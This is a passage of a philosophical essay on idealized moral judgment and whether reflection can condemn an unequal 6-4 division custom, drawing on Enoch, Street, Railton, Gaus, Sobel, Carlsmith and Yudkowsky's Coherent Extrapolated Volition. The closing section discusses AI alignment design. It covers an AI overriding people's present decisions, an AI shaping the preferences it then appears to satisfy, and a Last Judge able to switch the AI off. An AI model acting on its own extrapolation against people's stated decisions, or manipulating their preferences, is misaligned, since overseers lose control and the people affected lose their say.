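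He also distinguishes between endorsing an attitude and being glad that someone has it. Suppose a dictator will spare a hundred dissidents if you sincerely admire him. An impartial spectator would be glad if you did, but wouldn't want you to behave as the dictator does, so the dictator is still not admirable. Similarly, a spectator might be glad that a yellow feels no resentment, because resentment would lead her to hold out alone and get nothing. The spectator could still think that she had something to resent.

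Kauppinen's reply is the most promising for a conventionalist, because it gives people a reason to correct their reactions that doesn't depend on the corrected ones matching an independent truth. It also answers Enoch's point about our habit of trusting informed people. On his view, we trust them because choices based on poor acquaintance tend not to satisfy us for long.

Avoiding quarrels may not require impartiality. People stop contradicting one another once they all judge by the same standard, even if that standard is "greens should get more". The 6–4 convention already prevents failed meetings. Kauppinen would answer that moral judgment has to avoid conflict without relying on unusual circumstances, and has to help people satisfy their desires, whatever those are. A standard that favours greens works only while yellows put up with it, but that may be a very long time.

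### Standards a person already has

Sharon Street would answer that a person's values include standards for correcting them. Someone who thinks she must catch the last ferry, knows that it leaves from the north pier, and sees no reason to go there is mistaken by her own standards. We can say this without assuming that catching the ferry matters independently of what she values. Similarly, a shopper can find that her basket doesn't match her list, even though she alone decided what to put on it.

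Jurjako describes Street's view as a Humean form of constructivism. On this view, reasons come from our capacity for reasoning, but this capacity has little content of its own, and the motives that creatures like us happen to have must supply the rest. Kantian constructivists such as Korsgaard think reasoning itself supplies standards that every rational agent shares. If Street is right, Enoch's comparison with the watch fails, because a response can help determine what is valuable for someone and still conflict with her other responses.

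In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), Enoch replied to theories that derive standards from what it is to be an agent. He argued that even if agents must accept certain standards, someone could ask why she should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", who is very similar but doesn't have to accept them. The objection has less force against Street's modest standards. A green who asks whether to keep caring about anything at all presumably wants an answer that makes sense given what she cares about.

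This modesty limits what Street can criticize. She accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula, who wanted above all to torture people, could have reason to do it. She can condemn the 6–4 convention from the standpoint of a green who believes that equal work deserves equal shares, or who would be ashamed to take more than a friend gets. But she has no grounds for objecting to a green who puts custom first and accepts everything that follows from that.

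### Railton's natural facts

Railton offers a way to keep the natural reason for idealizing while rejecting non-naturalism. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk because he doesn't realise he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear liquids. Railton traces this wish to ordinary facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances. More information would make Lonnie a better judge of those facts, just as a new battery makes a watch a better guide to the time.

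Enoch can ask whether the informed wish still makes clear liquids good for Lonnie. If it does, we again need to know why informed wishes can make things good for someone. If the facts about his body alone make the liquids good for him, the wish is only evidence that they are, and the account is no longer response-dependent. A naturalist can accept that, because the facts are still of a kind that science studies. It is a bigger problem for a conventionalist, since the standard would no longer come from anything people follow or endorse.

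The informed self in such theories works best as an adviser. Jurjako illustrates this with an example from Michael Smith, in which someone loses a game of squash so badly that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A fully rational version of him would walk over and shake hands, but would advise the actual, furious player to leave the court politely, because he might hit his opponent if he went near him. Similarly, a yellow's ideal adviser could tell her to keep asking for 4 while greens ask for 6, and still hope that the custom ends.

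For morality, Railton adopts a social point of view that counts everyone's interests equally. He thinks a society that discounts some people's interests tends to produce discontent, which creates pressure for change. Like Hume's impartial sympathy, this point of view can favour equal division. Railton proposes it as a good account of what people have been concerned with when they talk about morality, but he does not claim that every rational person has a reason to adopt it. A green could therefore agree with him and still ask for 6.

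### What Enoch's challenge means for Gaus

Enoch also criticized Gaus's theory at length in *The disorder of public reason* (2013). Gaus idealizes too, because his Members of the Public deliberate better than the people they stand for. Kevin Vallier's *In Defense of Idealization in Public Reason* attributes to Enoch and Nicholas Wolterstorff the complaint that theories of this kind disregard what people actually accept, and so risk authoritarianism and disrespect. A yellow who rejects the 6–4 convention may be told that a more careful version of herself would accept it. That gives her little reassurance if the point was to avoid ordering her about on terms she rejects.

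Idealizing people less creates the opposite problem. *Public Reason and Idealization* (Brennan 2018) quotes the philosopher Jonathan Quong's summary of the dilemma. If we idealize people only slightly, even a ban on racial discrimination may fail because some of them would still reject it, but if we idealize them a lot, we might as well call the ban correct and stop talking about what people accept. Brennan thinks even Gaus, whose idealization is very mild, ends up imposing policies on most people for reasons that are not theirs.

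Gaus has a better answer than these criticisms suggest. He writes that moral truth is "not some sort of external target" that a society's rules aim at. He thinks the truth of moral claims depends on what people could endorse, so he doesn't need the natural reason for idealizing.

Gaus's own reason for idealizing comes from his account of blame, which says that we resent people only if we suppose they could have seen that they were doing wrong. How hard they should have thought about it depends on how much care people expect of one another, so this expectation sets the degree of idealization. It also varies with a person's role. Gaus remarks that the thought that may have been enough for a German bus driver in 1939 would not have been enough for a government minister. His earlier book *Justificatory Liberalism* used stricter conditions, many of which he later relaxed to make the theory more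 realistic.

Enoch also thought that Gaus undermined his own position by allowing some moral claims, such as claims about human rights, to hold in every society. Gaus replied that these claims depend on endorsement too, since people in every society could endorse them.

Vallier defends idealization provided that its standards come from the present commitments of a large majority of the public and do not attribute reasons to people that are too far from their actual commitments. This is a sensible response to the charge of disrespect, but if the yellows are a small minority, the standards for improving their judgment could come almost entirely from greens. In another work, *Moderate Idealization*, Vallier considers the worry that moderate standards will collapse into radical ones. If correcting some ignorance makes a person's judgment count for more, it is hard to say why we should stop before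 she knows everything.

Gaus's appeal to blame avoids this slide, because nobody expects a bus driver to know everything. But a society's expectations can be as lopsided as its customs. People may expect a green to think hard about repaying a debt but not about whether yellows get enough. A green who did only that would exercise all the care her society demands, so custom would help determine how carefully people must examine it.

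Some philosophers also doubt that blame requires rules the person blamed could endorse. Taylor, in *Public Justification and the Reactive Attitudes*, denies that resentment and similar attitudes depend on public justification. Sylvie Bláhová attributes to Taylor and R. Jay Wallace the view that blame requires only that the person blamed be susceptible to reasons. Bláhová defends Gaus by arguing that this view either conflicts with people's moral autonomy or, once spelled out, becomes Gaus's own test. If Taylor is right, a yellow need not show that a green could reason her way to equal shares before resenting her for asking for 6, and Gaus loses his main reason for idealizing.

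### Four places the conditions could come from

The replies to Enoch draw on different sources for the conditions of good judgment, and these sources commit a conventionalist to different things.

| Source of the conditions | Is it non-naturalist? | Could it condemn the 6–4 convention? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent moral truth | Yes, unless the truth is a natural fact | Yes, if the split really is unfair |
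| The meaning of moral words | Not by itself | Yes, if "fair" excludes shares that depend on colour |
| People's own standards | No | Only from the standpoint of those whose standards it violates |
| A practical purpose | No | Only if the purpose requires more than peace |

The simplest answer to Enoch is that some things are unfair whatever anyone thinks. If the split is unfair in this way, we should consult informed and impartial people for the same reason we charge a watch, which is to get a more accurate reading. We would still need grounds for thinking that such people are good at detecting unfairness, since someone brought up under a custom may use extra intelligence mainly to defend it. A conventionalist who accepts this answer can keep her account of where customs come from, but she would have to treat people's endorsement as evidence about which customs are good rather than as the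 source of those customs' authority.

The appeal to meaning starts from the fact that words have rules of use. If someone calls a split fair and her only stated reason is that it suits her, she has probably not understood the word. If "fair" partly means "acceptable from everyone's position", then impartiality is a condition for talking about fairness at all and needs no further defence. Michael Smith and others have similarly tried to derive truths about reasons from the concept of rationality, and Jurjako counts this as a form of naturalism.

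However, greens and yellows might not use "fair" in a way that excludes shares based on colour. If everyone in their society calls the customary share fair, competent speakers will say that 6–4 is fair and 5–5 is not. Even if the word did exclude such shares, a green could admit that her share is unfair and ask why she should care. The definition of "fair" wouldn't give her a reason.

The green who wondered why she should listen to an improved version of herself can find a more direct answer in her own standards. She would be annoyed to discover that she had bought a house without hearing about the damp, and she doesn't trust decisions she made in a temper. So she has reason to care what she would think if she were calm and knew the facts. She may also have reason to care what she would think if she didn't know her colour, but that depends on her standards. Many greens probably dislike the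 thought that they approve of a rule only because it favours them, and a critic can appeal to that dislike.

A practical purpose can justify impartiality even to people who don't value it for its own sake, provided they share the purpose. Greens who want only to avoid failed meetings can keep the 6–4 convention, but those who want yellows to accept their share willingly, rather than only because they would otherwise get nothing, have a reason to ask how the convention looks to yellows. The second aim is more demanding, and it isn't obvious that everyone who benefits from cooperation must have it.

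A conventionalist could recommend this aim as the true purpose of morality, but she would then need either an independent truth about what morality is for or evidence that people care about the aim. If she relies on the evidence, she is appealing to people's own standards again. Those standards may lead a thoughtful green and a thoughtful yellow to different verdicts, even after each has corrected every mistake they can recognise.

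## Whether ideal reflection gives one answer, and whose it is

Even a single yellow may reach more than one verdict, depending on how she corrects her mistakes. Suppose she wants to know whether she would be better off accepting the 6–4 convention, spending years campaigning against it, or moving to a poor village of yellows who share equally. On a full-information account of a person's good, the best life for her is the one she would want if she knew everything relevant about all three. This gives one answer only if one person can know that much and would want the same life however she learned it.

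### Knowing several lives from the inside

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls this approach "unworkable". The LessWrong contributor crazy88 and a co-author set out his argument, which starts from the claims that people can judge some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. So a yellow who has campaigned for thirty years can't find out what it is like to have lived contentedly on 4 units, because she would experience that life as a retired campaigner.

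Sobel considers using amnesia to get round this. The ideal yellow lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all her memories at the end. But suddenly remembering contentment alongside decades of anger may be nothing like having been content. She might also go mad, or become so perfect that she decides her ordinary self would be better off dead, much as we might judge our own lives too harshly after an accident that damaged our minds.

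Connie Rosati, who published similar criticisms in 1995, doubts that such a judge is conceivable. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) explains how choosing a life differs from choosing an ice cream flavor. Eating licorice ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but someone who chooses between a life spent attending to other people's feelings and one spent stubbornly ignoring them is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. A judge who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that this judge is hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible.

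David Velleman raised a related problem in a 1988 paper on Brandt's definition of "good". The same facts can be put in different words or pictures, and what a person wants may depend on which she gets. We could tell a yellow that she receives four-fifths of an equal share, or that she receives 4 units more than she would if the bargaining failed. Both are true, and she could hear both and still not know which to dwell on.

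Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* surveys the replies to Sobel. Anton Tupa argues that a judge could assess a life from facts about it, without taking up the point of view of the person living it. Stephen Campbell would have the judge compare lives two at a time and award points to settle ties, and he asks only for a ranking that is accurate, not perfectly precise. Gwern replies that Sobel's argument works only if the judge must never make a mistake, which is more than we could ask of any ethical theory.

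Campbell can accept rough accuracy because he ranks lives by how satisfying they feel, which he treats as a fact that a judge could get nearly right. A full-information account has no such fact, because if the informed yellow's preference is what makes a life good for her, there is nothing for that preference to be roughly accurate about. The reply works better for someone who treats the informed yellow's opinion as evidence, as crazy88 and the co-author recommend.

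### When a person's informed selves disagree

Sobel also objects that people's outlooks change as they age, so each person has many informed selves, who may give conflicting advice. The invented rankings below show how hard it can be to combine that advice.

| Informed yellow | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 20 | Campaign | Leave | Accept |
| At 40 | Leave | Accept | Campaign |
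| At 60 | Accept | Campaign | Leave |

Two of her three informed selves prefer campaigning to leaving, two prefer leaving to accepting, and two prefer accepting to campaigning. Whatever she does, a majority of them would rather she did something else. Awarding 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second doesn't help, because each option gets 3 points.

Crazy88 and the co-author suggest a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Simulated versions of a person, developed from different starting times and along different paths, vote and trade with one another. No one has to live every life, but no member can compare their own life with all the others. The parliament also needs rules for weighting votes, and these can change the result. If the yellow counts her 60-year-old self twice, because that self has seen the most, accepting the custom wins with 5 points. If she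 counts her 20-year-old self twice, because that self has the most life left, campaigning wins with 5.

A reader of Gwern's post thinks we can accept some disagreement among a person's informed selves. A good definition of "bald" needn't settle every case, and if some informed selves recommend one life and some another, perhaps neither life is better. This is sensible advice for someone planning her life, but it is less useful to a conventionalist who hoped that informed preferences would decide whether the 6–4 convention is bad for yellows, which they may leave open.

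### Taking advice from a better-informed self

Even a single informed self may, like the squash player's rational self, want things that wouldn't suit the actual person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and longs to work on a difficult problem, which has little to do with what would be good for the labourer. To avoid this problem, Railton treats the informed self as an adviser to the actual person.

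Shemmer objects that this adviser needs standards for adapting his own wishes to someone else's life, and the theory doesn't supply them. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, that shows what would suit John. If an informed self wants leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, we should suspect him of wanting the actual self to suffer. We could require the adviser to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting to promote someone's well-being, and well-being is what the theory was supposed to define.

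Shemmer proposes instead that someone the actual person has good reason to trust must be able to see the justification for the advice. Suppose the informed self has converted to a religion, and his information permitted the conversion without requiring it. He may want his actual self to convert too, but that doesn't make it reasonable for the actual self to do so. The requirement keeps the informed self from imposing his new enthusiasms. Shemmer argues, however, that the resulting account no longer matches what we ordinarily mean by well-being.

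The actual person may also see no reason to listen to her adviser. Norlin illustrates Rosati's point with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must have empathy to understand what this is like for them. If the woman has none, her adviser's wishes may move her no more than imagining a chocolate-obsessed version of herself would move someone who hates chocolate. Similarly, a green could admit that a version of her who knew how it felt to be yellow would give up the sixth unit, but object that this version is somebody else.

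Rosati doesn't think the adviser and the person she advises must be the same person in the ordinary sense. According to Shemmer, Rosati allows that the adviser can have authority if her standpoint addresses the concerns that made us want a wider view. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, adds that people's ideals are among their motives. Someone who admires generous people without being generous herself already has some reason to listen to a more generous version of herself. If she doesn't admire them, her adviser's empathy gives her no reason to listen.

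Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require knowing everything. A theory could instead appeal to what the yellow would want if she knew everything she is *capable* of knowing. Her adviser would then be someone she could recognise. But custom can affect what people are capable of knowing. If greens spend some of their extra units on schooling, their advisers will be better informed than hers.

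### Choosing a way to reflect

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the more general view that something is valuable for a person because an idealized version of them would value it. He is drawn to the view but doubts that it can give anyone an authoritative standard. Human values are a jumble of conflicting desires, habits and intuitions, so idealizing someone requires settling what their values are as well as how to act on them. If people were robots with a goal written in one place, we could make them better informed without changing the goal.

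Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate machines that bounce light off one another, for reasons Carlsmith can't understand. Carlsmith would prefer happy puppies. Perhaps his enlarged self has discovered something precious, or perhaps he has become a stranger with peculiar tastes. If the idealized self's attitudes determine what is valuable, Carlsmith can't check them against anything else and can only ask whether this was the right way to idealize him.

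The same question comes up with an ordinary book. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors and reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist may regard it as brainwashing before she reads it and as a revelation afterwards. If we distrusted every influence that would have worked whatever its content, we would have to distrust people's love of their home towns, which forms in roughly that way, but not the novel, which works because of its content. Yellows could have a book like this too, perhaps a beautiful memoir that leaves its readers at peace with getting 4.

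Carlsmith considers three ways to decide which process of reflection should count. One is to find a process that is best whatever the person thinks of it. Full information is the most promising candidate, because someone who has it can learn nothing more from the world. But knowing all the facts doesn't determine how much weight she should give a simple principle against a strong intuition. If we add that she should be calm or empathetic, we need a reason to prefer those qualities, and Carlsmith thinks that reason will itself be a value judgment.

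Another option is to let her present attitudes decide how she should reflect. But she may be as torn about that as she is about everything else. Someone who wants a colleague to suffer, and also wants to be rid of that desire, has two desires, and it isn't obvious why the second should take priority. This approach also implies that she can't be wrong about how to reflect. Yet she might reasonably turn against her favourite method if she learned that it would lead her to give up something she cherishes.

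The remaining option is to use the process she would choose if she were idealized, but this is circular, like choosing a voting system by a vote held under the best system. Her later self's approval offers little reassurance, since thorough brainwashing would also make her approve of the brainwashing. Adding checks doesn't solve the problem either. If she requires ten copies of herself to think for a thousand years before anyone trusts the result, she can always ask why she shouldn't require a hundred copies, or a billion years.

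Carlsmith allows that all reasonable processes might lead to the same place, or near enough. Even if they don't, he thinks people can still be wrong about how to get what they want. None of his remotely plausible idealized selves wants to devote his resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake for him, however much they disagree about other things. He can also treat these selves as advisers and trust some more than others. One he likes is a ghost that can travel anywhere in space and time and sees other people's lives vividly. He trusts it partly because it isn't much cleverer than he is.

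Beyond that, Carlsmith thinks people have to choose, and that their choices partly create the values they then live by. A friend of his was distressed to think that his own ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend would be free to reject that self.

This answer is reassuring, but it makes it harder to explain how an ideal self can correct anyone. If the friend may reject Voldemort, a green may reject the version of herself who would give up the sixth unit. Carlsmith admits he hasn't worked out how such choices can avoid being arbitrary without conforming to a further standard. His point about consensus is more useful to a critic of customs. If nearly every acceptable way of reflecting leads people to reject foot-binding, the critic needn't decide which way is best. The 6–4 convention is a closer case, and someone who picks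 a way of reflecting because it leads to equal shares already values equality.

How sure someone is to begin with also matters. A yellow with no settled view loses little by deferring to a long process of reflection, but one who is convinced that the split is unfair could lose something she cares about, and she has little reason to take that risk for a process she doesn't understand.

### What happened when philosophers stopped to think

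Researchers cannot test ideal reflection experimentally, but they have tested whether ordinary reflection stops the order and wording of problems from affecting people's judgments. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

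Each participant read two stories much like Singer's trolley cases, with a runaway boxcar in place of the trolley. In one, someone could divert the boxcar onto a sidetrack. In the other, someone could stop it by pushing a hiker in front of it or, in a different version, by pulling a lever that dropped a person into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Half had to wait 15 seconds before answering, with instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. Their median time on the first story was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the other half.

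On average, people rated diverting the boxcar 3.2 when they read that story first and 4.2 when they read it second. Among those who read about the hiker, 24% gave both acts the same rating when the sidetrack came first, and 45% did so when it came second. Philosophers were about as susceptible to the order as everyone else, and the extra thought did not detectably shrink the effect, although the sample was large enough to reveal even a small difference. Among the 99 philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two acts equally was 26% in one order and 56% in the other. The order seems to have affected them more than their colleagues, but the group was small enough that this difference may be due to chance.

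The same people then chose between two responses to a disaster that would otherwise kill several hundred. One would save a fixed number for certain, and the other was a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When the first choice they saw described the options by how many would die, 79% of philosophers and 83% of non-philosophers took the gamble. When it described them by how many would be saved, 32% of philosophers and 43% of non-philosophers did. This dependence on wording is much like the kind that worried Velleman.

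The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that such choices may be rational, because readers could take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have affected people's second choice in the same way, but those answers were closer to an even split.

Reflection did change people's views, but it didn't make them depend less on order. Of those who had to wait, 39% gave both boxcar acts the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. Philosophers' opinions on a general principle were steadier. About 60% agreed that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect, whichever story they had read first. In an earlier study by the same researchers, however, order had affected philosophers' answers to this question too. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later work has confirmed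 that order affects judgments about cases.

A minute or two of solitary thought falls far short of full information. An ideal reasoner would have considered the stories in both orders and noticed any inconsistency, so these results don't show that ideal reflection would depend on where it began. But they do make it risky to use thoughtful experts' current conclusions to predict those of ideal reflection. Noticing an inconsistency also may not remove the effect of order. Someone who decides to treat the two acts alike can either approve more of pushing the hiker or approve less of diverting the boxcar, and the story she read first may affect which she does.

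### When agreement between greens and yellows would count

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested individuals and did not measure whether people who reason together come to agree. But if order affects judgment, a shared order could make people's judgments more alike. Every green and yellow encounters the 6–4 split in childhood and hears the case for equal shares later, if at all. They may agree after long reflection partly because they all encountered the 6–4 split first.

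They could also converge without agreeing about the custom. If every green and every yellow reflects and concludes "I want the larger share", they all want the same kind of thing, but they will still clash whenever they meet. Michael Smith hopes that the desires of fully rational people would match in this way. To settle on a convention, people also need to agree on who gets what.

Human nature might produce the first kind of agreement. The reader who compared good lives with baldness expects informed people to be drawn to much the same things, such as fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy. But greens and yellows who all want these things will also want the units that help them get there, so sharing these desires won't settle who should get the sixth unit. An independent moral truth could settle it, if there is one and reflection reliably finds it. So could concern for one another's interests,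 if it is strong enough in both groups.

Shared conventions can help people look for agreement. Greens and yellows need common words, a way of taking turns to speak, and some understanding of what counts as evidence before they can compare reasons. But these conventions can favour one side. If yellows have learned to give way when they divide goods, they may give way in arguments too, and a green may hear a fair complaint as bad manners. Their discussion could then end in agreement because yellows stopped objecting.

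One check is to compare societies with different histories. Suppose greens get 6 in one society, yellows get 6 in another, and a third divides equally. If people in all three reflected carefully and came to favour equal division, the 6–4 custom could not have produced their agreement, although a bias all humans share still might have. If people in each society came to approve of their own custom, their agreement with each other would mainly be evidence of where they grew up.

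When people still disagree after reflection, somebody has to decide whose reflection counts. Suppose a society has 70 greens and 30 yellows, and after reflection every green favours 6–4 and every yellow favours 5–5. The greens' custom wins by 70 to 30 if each person gets one vote, but the result is a tie if each group gets one vote. Even after thinking hard about fairness, a green may sincerely prefer the first method and a yellow the second.

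## Aiming AI at what people would want on reflection

Anyone who built an AI to act on people's reflective wishes would have to decide in advance how to count the greens and the yellows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed such an AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The paper considers a superintelligence, an AI so much more capable than people that its goals could settle humanity's future. Yudkowsky thought its programmers had no special right to choose that future, and that any list of moral principles they wrote would contain mistakes. He wanted the AI to work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together, and then to act on those wishes where they agreed.

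Like the reflective-endorsement test and the hypothetical contract, the proposal replaces people's actual responses with improved ones. A philosopher can criticise a custom without specifying exactly how responses should be improved, but an engineer has to specify this precisely enough for a machine to do it.

### Volition, spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky imagines Fred choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond he wants. Fred decides on box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. His volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. A friend who hands him box A follows his decision but doesn't help him get the diamond.

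The Fred who knows where the diamond is hardly differs from the Fred who doesn't. Extrapolation gets riskier as the two grow apart, and Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of the risk:

- spread: how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is;
- muddle: how far it contradicts itself, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't;
- distance: how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person whose wish it supposedly is.

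A yellow's wish for 5 units could have any of these problems. If she would come to want 5 in half of her likely futures and settle for 4 in the others, her wish has a lot of spread. If she would resent getting 4 and feel ashamed of getting 5, it is muddled. If she would want 5 only after years of argument with people from other societies, it is at what Yudkowsky calls medium distance. At long distance, she would find her extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

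Yudkowsky doesn't think people should extrapolate one another's wishes very far. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision, because people are bad at predicting one another and too inclined to interfere for someone's own good. He thinks an AI needs different precautions. It would still give Fred's present decision some weight, but could override it if Fred would predictably be horrified later. The AI could therefore act on a wish that a contented yellow would deny having.

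### What happens when wishes conflict

In Yudkowsky's sense, extrapolated wishes cohere when many people clearly and strongly share them and few strongly oppose them. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. The AI would also need more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to prevent one. If our distant descendants would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that may justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not making everyone eat them. When wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the problem alone, call a programmer or shut down.

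Suppose informed greens want to keep the 6–4 convention and informed yellows want 5–5. Their wishes don't cohere, so the AI leaves the division alone and greens go on taking 6. Yellows end up with 4, just as they would if the AI had sided with the greens. Gaus's blameless liberty left them in the same position. The lower bar for prevention might let yellows block 6–4, but greens could also use it to block 5–5.

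Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules two days after first writing them down. If everything required compromise, abolishing that requirement would too, so humanity could get stuck with the programmers' first attempt. He decided the rules belonged to one possible future society. The initial design only had to determine what system people would want next, and that system might not use extrapolated wishes at all.

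### What each improvement requires

The four improvements draw on different kinds of standard.

| Improvement | Where the standard comes from | What it could do to the 6–4 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing more | Mostly facts | Greens learn that they didn't earn the larger share |
| Thinking faster | Facts, plus a view of good reasoning | Greens notice a conflict with their belief in equal shares for equal work |
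| Being more as we wish to be | The person's own ideals | A green becomes fairer, or more loyal to custom |
| Growing up farther together | Largely the designers | The custom disappears, survives or arises again |

The claim that Fred would switch boxes if he knew more is a prediction that can be right or wrong. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later defence of the proposal, gives a similar example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. Correcting her belief about the refrigerator requires no moral judgment. But Velleman's objection suggests that how a green learns the facts can matter. Living on 4 units for a month might change what a green wants even if seeing a table of yellows' incomes did not. Arbital concedes that even a phrase like "know more" seems complicated and value-laden.

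To illustrate thinking faster, Yudkowsky imagines someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, she would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear, and would prefer that. Which plan is better is again a matter of fact, because both have the same aim. On Arbital, the improvement also includes considering more moral arguments and judging which are valid. But as with reflective equilibrium, a green may make no logical mistake and still not know whether to give up equal shares or custom. The order in which she meets the arguments may affect her choice, as it affected the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment. An AI could try every order, but its designers would have to tell it what to do when the results differ.

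What a person would want if they were more as they wish to be depends on their own standards. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger even after he stopped believing in such beings, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. It concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

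Most people would accept that verdict, but it depends on letting one of Fred's desires overrule another. Arbital acknowledges the question of which parts of a person ought to control the rest. The answer is less obvious for a yellow who has learned to accept 4 units and wishes she felt less envy when she sees what greens get. If the AI makes her more like the person she wishes she were, she will become even more content, but the AI will be improving her by an ideal she learned from the custom. As with adaptive preferences, designers would have to judge morally which of these learned ideals to exclude.

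The condition that people had "grown up farther together" leaves the most to the designers, who would have to specify who meets whom, for how long and on what terms. Yudkowsky includes it because people develop by dealing with others, and a model of someone deciding everything alone in a padded cell would misrepresent them. He also hopes the model will capture the social forces that make people nicer, and would let it ignore others, such as the most appealing trash-talk television.

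For greens and yellows, those terms could decide the outcome. If they bargain in the model as they do now, the process that produced the 6–4 convention could easily produce it again. If the model hides their colours, O'Connor's survey suggests that they will usually settle on equal division. Both are ways of growing up together, and a designer can't use facts about greens and yellows to determine which one to simulate.

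Yudkowsky would let the extrapolated people decide which influences should count, but the AI must first extrapolate them somehow. As he puts it, "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." He adds that a person can't usefully ask what she would count as wisdom if she were wiser, because the question already assumes a definition of wisdom. She can ask what she would count as wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, then repeat the question from there. This avoids circular reasoning, but the designers' first choice of improvements has a good deal of influence over the later steps.

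A contributor to *CEV*, an online discussion of the tension between coherence and extrapolation, argues that the more we extrapolate people, the harder it becomes for their wishes to cohere. The phrase "grown up farther together", in the contributor's view, merely hides this difficulty. The contributor suggests combining people's wishes first and extrapolating the result. The order of these steps could decide whether the yellows' objection to the 6–4 convention ever appears. If nearly everyone approved of the convention and the AI combined their wishes first, the extrapolation would start from a shared wish to keep it. If the AI extrapolated each person first, yellows might reject the convention before their wishes were combined with those of greens.

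### Whose wishes go in

Yudkowsky would start from every human alive when the AI begins work, and Arbital gives them equal weight. The group includes infants and people who have never heard of AI. It leaves out animals, the dead and people not yet born, though the extrapolated population could decide to include them.

Suppose again that a society has 70 greens and 30 yellows, with 6 units for each green and 4 for each yellow. The next table shows how much influence each group would have under several rules.

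| Whose wishes count | Greens | Yellows |
|---|---|---|
| Each living person equally | 70% | 30% |
| Each person in proportion to their units | 78% | 22% |
| Each group equally | 50% | 50% |
| Each member of the next generation, if greens have one child each and yellows three | 44% | 56% |
| Only those who paid for the AI, if all were greens | 100% | 0% |

Arbital defends equal weight for living people as a Schelling point, an option that stands out as Grand Central Station did, because living people, unlike the dead, can object if the designers leave them out. According to a reply on the same page, equal weight may not stand out so clearly. It would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, whose cooperation the project may need. If the aim is to avoid conflict, the reply suggests, it would be more natural to give each person enough influence to keep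 them from defecting. Much the same reasoning led Gauthier's early bargainers to give greens 6 when they could do better without an agreement.

Arbital offers another reason for leaving out animals. If people ought to give animals a say, their extrapolated wishes will lead the AI to do so, and if they ought not to, including animals from the start would build in a mistake. But Arbital admits that the project's contributors could use the same argument to leave out the rest of humanity. Greens could also use it to leave out yellows, promising that improved greens will give yellows a say if they deserve one. Arbital therefore relies instead on fairness and on avoiding a fight over who controls the AI. Both reasons are sensible, but the designers have to accept them before the extrapolation begins.

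The same people would also have different wishes if they had grown up elsewhere. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a forager who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large grid of simulated cells would eventually go dark. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly form their preferences by using AI, so a system can help produce the wishes it is meant to satisfy. If an AI helped greens and yellows divide goods 6–4 for a generation, even fewer yellows might want 5, and the AI would then appear to be satisfying people's preferences better.

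### What protects a minority

Yudkowsky admitted that if 80% of extrapolated humanity agreed, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. When a correspondent said this made him uncomfortable, Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from people who believe in them, and that a programmer who wrote such rights into the design would be taking over the world. Yudkowsky guessed that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

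He suggested that a Last Judge might look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the AI off, but not change anything else. But someone from 1800 who was shown the United States of 2000 might have rejected that future out of disgust at interracial marriage. A green Last Judge could likewise reject a future in which yellows get 5. Choosing a broad-minded judge would help, but the designers would have to decide what counts as broad-minded.

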